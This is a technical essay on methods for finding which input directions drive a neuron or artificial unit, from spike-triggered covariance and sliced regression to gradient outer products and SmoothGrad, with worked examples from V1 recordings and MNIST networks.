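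For spherical noise that is not Gaussian, Samengo and Gollisch replace shuffling with random rotations. They take the component of each spike-triggered stimulus that lies in the candidate irrelevant subspace and randomize its direction within that subspace, keeping its length. If the subspace is irrelevant, this should not change the spread of the eigenvalues. In their 20-dimensional simulation, the test correctly identified two relevant directions from only 50 spikes, although the eigenvalues had no obvious baseline.

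An investigator who tests every unit in a layer also has to correct for the number of tests. With a 1% false-positive rate per unit, a layer of 4,000 units would produce about 40 false directions even if no unit had any direction left to find.

Estimating the covariance generally takes more data than estimating the average. *Sufficient Dimesion Reduction via Generalized Stein's Lemma* (2026) notes that second-order methods converge substantially more slowly than first-order ones, and avoids them when several responses depend on the same subspace. Each response has its own average, and if the responses are diverse enough, these averages span the subspace. This could also work for a group of units in one layer. For example, max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂) and 2max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂) have averages along different lines, so the two averages recover the plane without a covariance analysis. The method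 would fail if all the units had even responses, because every average would be zero.

### Extra directions in the visual cortex

The standard models of the primary visual cortex use one filter for a simple cell and two for a complex cell. Rust, Schwartz and colleagues tested these models on 18 simple and 41 complex macaque cells in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields* (2005). They showed each cell a random pattern of black and white bars that changed every 10 milliseconds, and analysed the 16 frames before each spike. The stimuli had up to 512 dimensions, and the recordings contained an average of 229 spikes per dimension. They used the staged test to find significant directions, with 500 time-shifted spike trains and a 99% confidence interval.

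Every simple cell had between one and three excitatory filters in addition to the average. Many complex cells also had more excitatory filters than the standard model predicts. One had a weak average, seven excitatory filters and seven suppressive ones. Rust and colleagues found suppressive filters in 41 of the 59 cells. On average, strong suppression reduced the response to the most effective excitatory stimuli by 63%.

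For some complex cells, they also checked that the extra filters affected responses to new stimuli, by turning individual filters into short films and showing them to the same cell. The two-filter model predicted only a weak response to the film of the example cell's sixth filter, but the cell responded strongly, as the full model had predicted. Adding a suppressive filter to an excitatory film reduced the response. This is better evidence than the eigenvalues alone, because filters produced by an error in the covariance analysis would be unlikely to predict responses to new films.

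The black and white bars could have caused such errors, because the covariance method's usual guarantee requires Gaussian stimuli. In a simulation by Schwartz and colleagues, binary noise produced two false suppressive filters alongside two real ones. Rust and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the stimuli to have nearly equal variance in all directions at each level of excitation. They also tested six cells with both binary and Gaussian noise and found similar numbers of filters with similar shapes. The brief silence after each spike can also create false suppressive filters, but these would look like delayed copies of the excitatory filters, and Rust and colleagues almost never saw such copies.

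The number of filters found depends partly on the amount of data. Rust and colleagues confirmed this by analysing different numbers of spikes from the same cells, and treat their counts as lower bounds. They suggest that an earlier study of complex cells in cats found only two filters in most cells because it recorded fewer spikes. With millions of noise inputs, an artificial unit may have many statistically significant directions that hardly affect its activation, so it is important to report the eigenvalues' sizes as well as their number.

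Having many filters also makes the response curve harder to measure. With ten bins per filter, two filters require a grid of 100 bins, and seven require ten million. Rust and colleagues noticed that the firing rate usually depended on a weighted sum of squared filter outputs. They therefore computed one such sum for the excitatory filters and another for the suppressive filters, and measured the response on a 17-by-17 grid of the two sums. A formula with both subtractive and divisive suppression explained at least 94% of the variance across the bins in every cell with suppressive filters. With an artificial unit, an investigator can evaluate f directly at chosen points in the recovered subspace, but the number of points in a full grid still grows exponentially with the number of filters.

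## Directions that the average and covariance miss

A unit that multiplies the outputs of three perpendicular filters of length 1, f = z₁z₂z₃, depends on three directions, but under white noise of unit variance its average and its second-moment matrix M are both zero. The average consists of terms such as E[z₁z₂z₃·z₁], in which z₂ and z₃ each appear once. These terms are zero because the filter outputs are independent and have mean zero. The entries of M multiply f by two filter outputs, which still leaves at least one of the three with an odd power. Someone who used only the average and M would therefore find no relevant directions, although the unit's activation has the same variance as that of a linear unit with a filter of length 1.

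### The first two terms of an expansion

Hermite polynomials show where the missing information is. They are a sequence of polynomials, one for each degree, that suit normally distributed inputs much as sines and cosines suit periodic signals. The first three are

h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

If z has a standard normal distribution, each polynomial has mean zero and variance one, and any two of them are uncorrelated. Any response curve with finite variance therefore has an expansion

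g(z) = β₀ + β₁h₁(z) + β₂h₂(z) + β₃h₃(z) + …, with βₖ = E[g(z)hₖ(z)].

For a unit with one filter w of length 1, the average is β₁w and M is √2β₂wwᵀ. Together they measure only the first two coefficients. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, point out that β₁², β₂² and the squares of the later coefficients add up to the variance of the response. For a ReLU with no threshold, the first term accounts for 73% of the variance and the second for 23%, which leaves little for the later terms. For the curve z³ − 3z, the third term accounts for all of the variance, so both methods miss the filter.

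With several filters, the terms are products such as h₂(z₁)h₁(z₂), and the degree of a term is the sum of the degrees of its factors. The unit z₁z₂z₃ is a single term of degree three. The first-degree terms contribute ‖a‖² to the variance of the activation, where a is the average, and the second-degree terms contribute half the sum of the squared entries of M. If these two contributions add up to much less than the unit's total variance, higher-degree terms matter, although they may involve only directions that the investigator has already found.

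Squaring a noisy estimate of M inflates the second number in the comparison. With 784 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, sampling error alone would add about 30 times the unit's variance to that number. The investigator can avoid this by estimating M separately from two halves of the data and multiplying matching entries of the two estimates, whose errors are independent.

Averages of f(x)xᵢxⱼxₖ estimate the third-degree terms directly, but for a 784-pixel image they form a table of 482 million entries. Changing the response so that the average or M is no longer zero often takes less computation.

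### Transforming the response

Suppose the investigator applies a function T to the recorded activations. Like capping them, this cannot introduce new relevant directions, but it does change the Hermite coefficients. Squaring z₁z₂z₃, for example, gives

E[f²(z₁² − 1)] = E[z₁⁴ − z₁²]·E[z₂²]·E[z₃²] = 3 − 1 = 2.

The calculation is the same for z₂ and z₃, so the second-moment matrix of f² has three eigenvalues of 2. Their eigenvectors span the relevant subspace. The investigator can square the activations already recorded, without running the network again.

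Squaring works because inputs with large activations of either sign tend to have filter outputs far from zero. M gives the positive and negative groups opposite weights, so their contributions cancel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains more generally that white noise has the same covariance in every direction, and that weighting it by a suitable function of the response can break this symmetry within the relevant subspace.

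*Learning Polynomials of Few Relevant Dimensions* (Chen and Meka, 2020) introduced this method as filtered PCA. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (2020) uses a version that keeps only the inputs with large responses and looks for the direction in which their covariance is most unusual. This approximately recovers one direction in the relevant subspace. Finding the others was much harder and is the paper's main technical contribution.

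The number of inputs required depends on T. A few extreme inputs dominate the average of f², which makes it noisy. Using the absolute value of f instead reduces the three eigenvalues from 2 to 0.51 but reduces the sampling error even more. With the mean subtracted, the absolute value needs roughly half as many inputs as the square.

Some transformations restore the average instead of M. For example, z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, so if T is 1 for activations above 2 and 0 otherwise, the transformed unit is a simple threshold unit. Its average points along the filter.

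No transformation of the response helps with sign(z₁z₂z₃), which is 1 if the product is positive and −1 if it is negative. Because this response has only two values, applying any function to it is the same as multiplying it by one constant and adding another. Multiplying by a constant leaves a zero average at zero, and adding a constant changes neither the average nor M. The response is also independent of any two of the three filter outputs, so knowing z₁ and z₂ doesn't help predict whether it is 1 or −1.

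A network's graded values are therefore worth keeping. Borji and Lin's class averages used only the class that the network chose, so the response for each class was either chosen or not chosen. The network's score for each class contains more information, and an investigator can transform it in many ways.

### Slicing by activation

Choosing a good transformation requires some idea of how the unit responds. Slicing avoids this requirement. It sorts the inputs by activation, divides them into groups called slices, and computes the mean and covariance of the inputs in each slice. With white noise, the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 along every irrelevant direction in every slice, apart from sampling error. A direction along which the mean or variance differs from these values in some slice must therefore have a component in the relevant subspace.

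Sliced inverse regression, which Ker-Chau Li introduced in 1991, compares the means. For z³ − 3z, three slices are enough:

| Activation | Filter outputs in the slice | Share of inputs | Mean filter output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | below −2 | 2.3% | −2.37 |
| −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | 95.4% | 0 |
| Above 2 | above 2 | 2.3% | 2.37 |

The covariance matrix of the three slice means has an eigenvalue of 0.26 along the filter and 0 in every other direction, so the method recovers a filter that both the average and M miss.

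The slice means are all zero for z₁z₂z₃, because reversing the signs of any two filter outputs leaves the activation unchanged. Sliced average variance estimation still works because it uses each slice's covariance instead. It subtracts this covariance from the identity matrix, squares the difference and averages the squares over the slices. The variance along each filter is above 1 in slices with large positive or negative activations and below 1 in slices with activations near zero, and squaring prevents these differences from cancelling.

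*Estimating multi-index models with response-conditional least squares* (Klock, Lanteri and Vigogna, 2020) compares the conditions under which each method finds the whole relevant subspace. For sliced inverse regression, the mean of the inputs along every relevant direction must vary with the response. For the covariance version, either the mean or the mean square must vary, which is a weaker condition on the unit, but the method makes stronger assumptions about the inputs. Gaussian noise satisfies these assumptions. There is no known rule for the best number of slices. Narrower slices separate the activations better but contain fewer inputs.

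Klock and colleagues propose fitting a linear regression within each slice. Each slope estimates the unit's average gradient over that slice, and together the slopes can span several directions. The error is proportional to √(D/n) for n inputs in D dimensions. However, the slope is zero in every slice for a symmetric response such as z². A two-valued response has only two slices, so none of these methods can recover the directions of sign(z₁z₂z₃).

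### Two measures of difficulty

For a unit with one filter, the information exponent is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 for which βₖ is not zero. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced it in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020) to study a training method that uses each sample once. They found that, except in the simplest tasks, the method uses almost all its data to get a first rough alignment with the hidden direction, and then progresses quickly.

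The information exponent can overestimate the difficulty because it doesn't account for transformations of the response. Damian and colleagues therefore define the generative exponent, k*, as the lowest information exponent possible after any transformation of the response. Equivalently, k* is the lowest degree k for which hₖ(z), averaged over inputs with the same activation, is nonzero at some activations.

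| Response curve | Information exponent | Generative exponent |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, z) | 1 | 1 |
| z² | 2 | 2 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 |

For polynomials of any degree, the generative exponent is 2 if the curve is even and 1 otherwise. The last curve in the table is much harder. It is zero at z = 0, rises to a peak at z = 1 and at z = −1, and then falls towards zero. Any activation below the peak can come from inputs with z² below or above 1. These two groups balance exactly, so the mean of z² is 1 at every activation level, and neither slicing nor transforming the activations reveals a change in variance.

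This balance depends on the strength of the input noise. Doubling σ from 1 to 2 breaks it, and M then has an eigenvalue of −0.10 along the filter after the inputs are rescaled to unit variance. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) calls response functions with a generative exponent above 2 "extremely fine-tuned". It also finds that noise in the response can make even some units with k* = 2 difficult to identify, but ordinary artificial units have no such noise.

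### How many random inputs are necessary

In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) extend the generative exponent to units with several filters. They give an algorithm that provably recovers the relevant subspace without knowing the response function, using on the order of D^(k*/2) samples, or D if k* is at most 2. They also prove that low-degree methods, which compute polynomials of limited degree from the data, need at least on the order of this many samples.

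With 784 input dimensions, D^(k*/2) is 784 for k* = 2, about 22,000 for k* = 3, 615,000 for k* = 4 and 480 million for k* = 6. These values show how fast the required number of samples grows with k*, but the actual number also depends on a constant factor in the theorem, which varies by unit and can be very large.

The lower bound does not cover every algorithm. Trying candidate subspaces one by one needs only about D samples, but there are too many candidates for this to be practical. Theorists conjecture that low-degree methods are as powerful as any fast algorithm that tolerates noise. But Damian and colleagues mention fast algorithms that beat the bound for certain noise-free responses by exploiting periodic structure. An artificial unit's activation is noise-free, so similar algorithms may work for some units.

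The algorithm combines Hermite terms with a form of slicing. For k = 3, it arranges the third-degree Hermite terms of each input in a matrix with D rows and D² columns. It then multiplies the matrices of every pair of different inputs and sums the products, giving more weight to pairs with similar responses. The leading eigenvectors of the sum estimate the relevant directions. Because the weights depend on the similarity of the responses, the sum covers many transformations at once. The algorithm leaves out the product of each input's matrix with itself because including these products would add a lot of sampling error, raising the requirement for k = 3 from D^(3/2) to D^(5/3) samples.

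### Finding directions in steps

Some directions become easier to find once others are known. Consider a unit that computes sign(z₁(1 + z₂z₃)). Its output takes only two values, so transforming it cannot help. Its M is zero, and its average is 0.63 along the first filter. After finding that filter, the investigator can calculate z₁ for every input and multiply each response by the sign of z₁. This gives sign(1 + z₂z₃), whose second-moment matrix has eigenvalues of 0.12 and −0.65 in the plane of the other two filters.

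Damian, Lee and Bruna generalise this procedure by treating the filter outputs found so far as part of the response. At each step they find the lowest degree that reveals a new direction, and k* is the largest of these degrees. The unit in the example has steps of degree 1 and 2, so k* is 2. For sign(z₁z₂z₃), the first step has degree 3. The sign of a product of r filter outputs, which theorists call a parity, has a k* of r.

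ReLU networks are easier by this measure. A ReLU network of any depth, with or without thresholds, computes a continuous piecewise linear function, and Damian, Lee and Bruna prove that k* is at most 2 for any such function. For a fixed function of K filter outputs, the number of samples needed therefore grows only in proportion to the input dimension.

The result may be of limited practical help for a particular unit, because the constant factor can grow exponentially with the number of filters. A ReLU network can also closely imitate a parity by replacing each sudden jump with a steep slope. Its k* is then at most 2, but only the rare inputs that land on a slope produce graded activations. Collecting enough of these inputs might require so many random inputs that the unit would be as difficult in practice as a true parity.

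On the other hand, units with a large k* are unusual. Damian, Lee and Bruna show that almost every linear transformation of the filter outputs, applied before the response function, gives k* of at most 2. For example, sign(z₁z₂z₃) becomes easier to identify if the noise gives z₁ and z₂ a correlation of 0.5. Their product is then positive two thirds of the time, so the average has a component of 0.27 along the third filter. But an investigator who doesn't know the filters cannot aim for this correlation, and an arbitrary change to the noise in a high-dimensional space may correlate the filter outputs only slightly.

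### Choosing inputs instead of drawing them

All these bounds assume that the samples come from a fixed random distribution. They do not apply when someone probing a network chooses the inputs, or uses the unit's earlier responses to decide which inputs to try next.

The parity unit shows how much this helps. If the investigator adds white noise of unit variance to an input whose filter outputs are (1, 1, 1), the activation-weighted average of the noise is 0.23 along each filter. If the starting outputs are (1, 1, −1), the average is −0.23 along the first two filters and 0.23 along the third. Repeating the experiment around a few more inputs reveals all three directions. The investigator need not know the filters in advance, because a random starting input almost always has three nonzero filter outputs. In 784 dimensions, about 43,000 noise samples around (1, 1, 1) give an average whose cosine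 with the direction of the expected average is 0.95.

Choosing the starting input more carefully further reduces the number of samples needed. The investigator takes one input with response 1 and another with response −1, and repeatedly halves the line between them to find a point where the response changes. About 20 evaluations locate it precisely. At least one filter output is zero at that point, and usually only one. If the noise is too weak to reverse the signs of the other two outputs, the unit behaves like a one-filter threshold unit. The average then points along that filter, and with about 11,000 samples the cosine between them is 0.95.

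Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) prove a general result of this kind in *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries*. They average noise around many inputs to get the gradients of a smoothed version of the function, then find the directions that these gradients share. For a given bound on how sharply the function varies, the number of evaluations is a fixed power of the input dimension. The method also works for two-valued functions if the boundary between the two values has a small enough area, as it does for parities of a few filter outputs.

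Their paper compares random and chosen inputs on a harder problem than identifying a noise-free unit. The goal is to find the best approximation from a class of functions, even when an adversary has chosen the responses. With random samples alone, the complexity is a power of the dimension, and the exponent rises as the allowed error falls, even for a single ReLU. Choosing the inputs removes the exponent's dependence on the error. The *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* describes another method with chosen inputs, which recovers the relevant subspace from about D² samples.

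### Searching for informative projections

The methods so far rely on Gaussian noise or something close to it. Maximally informative dimensions, the method introduced in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, works for any input distribution. It searches for the projection of the input that carries the most information about the response. For a spiking neuron and a direction v, let t = v·x. The information per spike is

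I(v) = Σₜ P(t | spike) log₂[P(t | spike)/P(t)].

The information that a projection onto v carries about spikes is zero if the stimuli before spikes have the same distribution along v as all stimuli. Correlations in the inputs affect both distributions, so the method does not have to remove them. No projection can carry more information than the full input, and projecting onto the relevant subspace loses none, so that subspace reaches the maximum.

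For an artificial unit, the investigator can divide the activations into bins with equal numbers of inputs and measure how much information a projection of the input carries about the bin. The full input determines the activation exactly, so with eight bins it carries log₂8, or 3 bits. If the best single projection carries only 2 bits, the unit probably has more than one filter. For a neuron, physiologists have to estimate the total information by presenting the same stimuli repeatedly.

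In simulations, the method recovered filters much more accurately than the average did. One model neuron had a single filter and a threshold, and received 30-by-30-pixel patches of photographs as input. The cosine between the average and the filter was only 0.14, even with unlimited data and the standard correction for correlations. The cosine for the most informative direction, estimated from about 50,000 spikes, was 0.92. A model auditory neuron received either English or Russian speech as input. The averages for the two languages differed from each other and from the true filter, while the most informative directions almost coincided with it.

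The search takes a lot of computation because I(v) can have several local maxima. The algorithm follows the gradient of the information but sometimes accepts a worse direction, which lets it escape poor maxima. It makes these moves less often as the search continues. A search for two directions at once had to phase out these moves ten times more slowly than a search for one. The expected error is proportional to the number of input dimensions divided by the number of spikes, and roughly doubles for two directions.

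The number of histogram bins also grows exponentially with the number of directions, as it does for a response curve with several filters. According to the paper, the method should be most useful for at most about ten directions. Searching for too few directions at a time can give wrong answers. For example, if the inputs are correlated and the unit has two filters, the most informative single direction may lie partly outside the relevant subspace.

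The amount of information that a direction carries can also be misleading. In a simulated complex cell with two filters, the best single direction carried about 60% of the total information, but a random direction often carried as much because natural images are strongly correlated. The best pair of directions carried about 90%, which matched the information carried by the true pair of filters within the margin of error.

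The method can in principle recover the three directions of sign(z₁z₂z₃), because it uses the whole distribution along a projection rather than only its mean and variance. The output of a single filter carries no information about this unit's response, but the projection onto z₁ + z₂ + z₃ carries about a tenth of a bit. A search for this projection from a random start would have almost no signal to guide it. Under white noise in 784 dimensions, a random direction typically carries about two billionths of a bit, while a histogram with 20 bins and a million inputs would show about a hundred-thousandth of a bit by chance alone.

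## Using weights and gradients instead of sampling

The methods so far need only inputs and activations. Someone who has the whole network can also read its weights and use standard software to compute the gradient of a unit's activation at any input. For some networks, the weights give the activation-weighted average a and the second-moment matrix M exactly. Gradients can also reveal directions that both a and M miss, such as the three filters of z₁z₂z₃.

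### Formulas for one hidden layer

Belrose and Rigg derive the linear and quadratic functions that best approximate a network with one hidden layer when its inputs are Gaussian. Consider a unit that adds up ReLUs,

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where hidden unit j has filter wⱼ, bias bⱼ and output weight vⱼ. Under white noise of unit variance, the slope of the best linear approximation is a, and the best quadratic approximation is

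f(x) ≈ E[f(x)] + a·x + ½xᵀMx − ½tr(M),

where tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries. This follows from a regression of f on the terms xᵢ, xᵢxₖ (for i < k) and xᵢ² − 1. These terms have mean zero and are uncorrelated under white noise, so each coefficient is the mean of f times the term, divided by the term's variance. The variance is 2 for xᵢ² − 1 and 1 for the other terms, which makes the coefficients aᵢ, Mᵢₖ and Mᵢᵢ/2.

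The required means are integrals over all the input dimensions, but each hidden unit depends on the input only through one normally distributed number, yⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ. Belrose and Rigg split every input component into a part that is linear in yⱼ and a remainder that is independent of it. This leaves only one-dimensional integrals, which have exact formulas for ReLU and GELU. For ReLUs, the results are

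a = Σⱼ vⱼ Φ(bⱼ/sⱼ) wⱼ and M = Σⱼ vⱼ [p(bⱼ/sⱼ)/sⱼ] wⱼwⱼᵀ.

Here sⱼ is the length of wⱼ, p is the standard normal density, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The factor Φ(bⱼ/sⱼ) is the probability that hidden unit j is on. The factor in M is the density of yⱼ at zero, where the ReLU has its kink.

The average fails for max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) because the two hidden filters point in opposite directions, so their contributions to a cancel. M still works because wwᵀ is the same for w and −w, so their contributions to M add up.

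These formulas have no sampling error, so even a tiny eigenvalue reflects real curvature. The relevant subspace also lies within the span of the filters wⱼ, but this may barely narrow it down if the hidden layer has more units than the input has dimensions, because the filters can then span the whole input space. The eigenvalues of M are more informative because they show which directions contribute most to the unit's mean curvature.

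### How well a quadratic describes a digit classifier

Belrose and Rigg tested the approximations on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST digits. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. They measured this on samples from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one for each digit, with the same means and covariances as the real images, rather than on white noise or real digits.

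The quadratic behind the 95% figure also depended partly on sampling. A quadratic in 784 pixels has 307,720 second-degree terms, and the covariance matrix of those terms has about 95 billion entries. This matrix is diagonal for white noise, which makes the solution easy to compute, but it is too large to use for the mixture. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from the white-noise solution and adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. Their result shows that some quadratic describes the network well on digit-like inputs, but not that the white-noise M does.

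The linear approximation became worse during training. Its unexplained variance started to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and did so until about step 4,000, while the quadratic approximation's stayed nearly constant. An activation-weighted average may therefore describe an early version of a network better than the finished one.

In a second experiment, Belrose and Rigg arranged the linear coefficients for the ten digits in a matrix and used a singular value decomposition to find and rank its ten most important input directions. Removing the top four from every real test image reduced the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to about chance, although people could still read the digits. The network clearly depends on these directions. However, digits vary much more along some directions than others, so a comparison with ten other high-variance directions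 would show how much of the accuracy loss is specific to the directions from the linear approximation.

### Layers that are exactly quadratic

Some networks need no approximation. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study bilinear layers, whose hidden units multiply two filter outputs instead of applying a function such as ReLU. A hidden unit with filters w and v computes (w·x)(v·x), and any weighted sum of such units has the form

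f(x) = xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)²,

where Q is a symmetric matrix that comes directly from the weights, and λᵢ and qᵢ are its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Under white noise of unit variance, a is zero and M equals 2Q. A covariance analysis with enough samples would therefore recover the entire function, but reading Q from the weights is faster and exact. The description also holds for every input, not just for Gaussian noise.

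Pearce and colleagues trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer and computed Q for each class. A small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors responded to the top stroke at different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom part. Separately trained networks had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. In networks trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors picked out isolated pixels, a sign of overfitting. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

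Pearce and colleagues also tested a network whose intended task they knew, which was to answer "true" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. When pixel values are measured from mid-grey, a negative is the original with its sign reversed, so this is the kind of even response that the average misses. The analysis found one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity. They had to train their own bilinear network for this test because their method doesn't work on the network from the original challenge.

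Bilinear layers are a realistic option for language models. Pearce and colleagues found that these layers match the loss of SwiGLU, a common gated layer, for equal training time and do slightly worse for equal amounts of data. But the quadratic form only describes a single layer as a function of the activations entering it. Two bilinear layers in a row produce a polynomial of degree four.

### Deeper networks

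Belrose and Rigg's formulas are also limited to one hidden layer. The values entering a second layer are sums of ReLU outputs, which are not Gaussian, so the one-dimensional integrals no longer give the right answer.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) approximates the distribution of activations at each layer instead. The method tracks the mean, the covariance and, for greater accuracy, higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested it on ReLU networks with random weights, 256 units per layer and white-noise inputs. For the same amount of computation, the squared error of the estimated mean output was about 1,000 times smaller than with sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version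 did worse than sampling.

Their experiments estimate mean outputs, which are closely related to activation-weighted averages. If the mean of the input noise shifts slightly, the mean output changes at a rate given by the average gradient, which equals the activation-weighted average a when the noise has unit variance. Differentiating an estimate of the mean output with respect to the input mean would therefore estimate a.

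Using a network's weights instead of sampling could help with rarely active units. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs, with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually include no such event. But the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and extending it to trained networks is an open problem.

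### The gradient outer product

Computing a gradient takes only a few times as long as computing an activation, however many layers the network has. The gradient outer product is the average

G = E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ].

For any direction v of length 1, vᵀGv = E[(v·∇f(x))²], which is the mean squared slope of the unit along v. For white noise with variance 1, a is the mean of the gradients, so G − aaᵀ is their covariance matrix.

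If f is smooth, the range of G is exactly the relevant subspace. As before, f(x) = g(Wᵀx), where the columns of W span the relevant subspace. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = W∇g(Wᵀx), so every gradient lies in that subspace, and so does the range of G.

Suppose the range of G were smaller than the relevant subspace. Then some direction v in the relevant subspace would have vᵀGv = 0. Since vᵀGv is the mean squared slope along v, the slope would be zero at every input. Moving the input along v would never change the activation, so a smaller subspace would determine the response. This contradicts the definition of the relevant subspace as the smallest one that does. *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives this argument for any input distribution whose density is positive everywhere.

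For the unit z₁z₂z₃, a and M are both zero, but G still identifies the relevant subspace. The unit's gradient in the coordinates of the three filters is (z₂z₃, z₁z₃, z₁z₂). Under white noise of unit variance, each component has a mean square of 1 and the mean product of any two components is zero, so G has three eigenvalues of 1. Finding the subspace doesn't even require an accurate estimate of G, because each gradient lies exactly in the subspace and three gradients at random inputs almost always span it.

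The result extends to ReLU networks because their activations are continuous and kinks do not affect the average of squared slopes. For max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂), G has eigenvalues 0.75 along u₁ + u₂ and 0.25 along u₁ − u₂. The gradients that software returns are enough to calculate G.

For a deep unit, G may have as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are input dimensions, and the investigator must decide which of them matter. The eigenvalues measure how steeply the activation changes along a direction, not how much that direction affects the activation overall. In the unit z₁ + 0.01 sin(10,000z₂), for example, the sine term never changes the activation by more than 0.01 and produces about 0.005% of its variance. But its slope varies between −100 and 100, so G has an eigenvalue of 5,000 along the second filter and 1 along the first.

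G also does not show how the network computes the response. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that all networks that exactly fit the same one-filter function have the same G, even if their hidden units point in other directions. G may still be linked to the weights. If W here is a layer's weight matrix, *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) describes the hypothesis that WᵀW in a fully trained network is highly correlated with the gradient outer product with respect to that layer's input. This would indicate which directions matter to the network's output, but not which of them a particular unit uses.

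### Units whose activation jumps

For sign(z₁z₂z₃), as for a simple threshold unit, software would return gradients of zero, so G would be 0. Often the simplest solution is to differentiate a graded value from one step earlier in the network, such as a class score instead of the chosen class.

If the network has no suitable graded value, smoothing provides one. Let ε be white noise of unit variance and define fₕ(x) = E[f(x + hε)], the mean activation when noise of standard deviation h surrounds the input x. Stein's lemma gives the gradient of this function:

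∇fₕ(x) = E[f(x + hε)ε]/h.

The right side is the activation-weighted average of the noise around x, divided by h. Computing it requires only activations, so it works even when f is discontinuous. Averaging ∇fₕ(x)∇fₕ(x)ᵀ over many inputs x gives the smoothed gradient outer product. For sign(z₁z₂z₃), if both the inputs and the added noise have unit variance, this matrix has three eigenvalues of 0.041. With h = 0.5, they rise to 0.30. A smaller h blurs the function less but magnifies the sampling error, because the average is divided by h.

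Smoothing does not hide any relevant direction if f is bounded. If fₕ does not change along v, then f and a copy of f shifted along v have the same smoothed version. Bounded functions with the same Gaussian-smoothed version can differ only on a set of inputs with probability zero, so f does not change along v either. Yuan and colleagues prove a similar result for differentiable functions that need not be bounded.

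Yuan and colleagues make two independent estimates of the smoothed gradient at each point and multiply one by the other, which keeps squared sampling errors out of the matrix. They designed their method for a fixed dataset, so they have to reweight the data to imitate Gaussian noise around each point, but someone probing a network can generate that noise directly.

Diakonikolas and colleagues, whose method averages noise around chosen inputs, also shrink each input slightly before adding the noise, which leaves the overall distribution of the inputs unchanged. Without this shrinking, adding noise with h = 0.5 to white noise of unit variance in 784 dimensions would increase the average squared length of the inputs by 25%, or about five standard deviations. Smoothing would then describe the unit on inputs that the original noise almost never produces.

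### SmoothGrad and LIME

A popular way of explaining a classifier's decision is equivalent to reverse correlation around one image. The gradient of a class score at an image shows which pixels the score is most sensitive to, but the resulting map often looks noisy because the gradient can change sharply over small distances. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. If the image is x₀ and the noise ε now has variance σ², Stein's lemma gives

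E[∇f(x₀ + ε)] = E[f(x₀ + ε)ε]/σ².

SmoothGrad estimates the left side, and the right side is the activation-weighted average of the noise around x₀, divided by σ². With enough samples, the two methods therefore produce the same picture if f has no jumps.

LIME, another explanation method, changes an input at random, records the model's responses and fits a simple model to them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that a version of LIME also converges to the same result. Their version adds Gaussian noise to continuous inputs and fits an ordinary linear regression, without weighting the samples or penalising large coefficients. With noise of covariance Σ, both this version and SmoothGrad converge to

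Σ⁻¹cov(x₀ + ε, f(x₀ + ε)).

For white noise, this is the covariance between the noise and the activation, divided by σ².

The proof doesn't cover LIME's default settings for images. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, explain that default LIME divides an image into regions and randomly replaces some of them, for example with black. On ImageNet, the distance between the altered images and the original is about 70% of the original's length as a vector, so they are not close to it. LIME gives distant samples less weight. With 20 regions and the default setting, a sample missing half its regions has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so the penalty on large coefficients dominates the fit, and explanations from different random seeds can disagree even with 16,384 samples.

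SmoothGrad has the same limitations as other local averages, so a single result may not match any of the filters in a unit that has several. However, multiplying each SmoothGrad vector by its own transpose and averaging over many images gives the smoothed gradient outer product, which shows all the directions together.

SmoothGrad usually needs fewer samples than an average of activations. Agarwal and colleagues prove bounds on the number of samples that grow with the logarithm of the input dimension for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the dimension itself for their version of LIME. In their experiments, the two methods nearly agreed after about 100 samples, but those networks had at most 15 input features, so the difference in the number of samples needed would have been small.

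### Gradients from a fitted model

An investigator who has only a fixed set of inputs and responses can't compute the unit's gradients, but can fit a model to the data and use the model's gradients instead. In *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) show that this can reveal the relevant subspace long before the model predicts accurately. They use kernel ridge regression, which predicts the response to a new input from that input's similarity to each input in the dataset.

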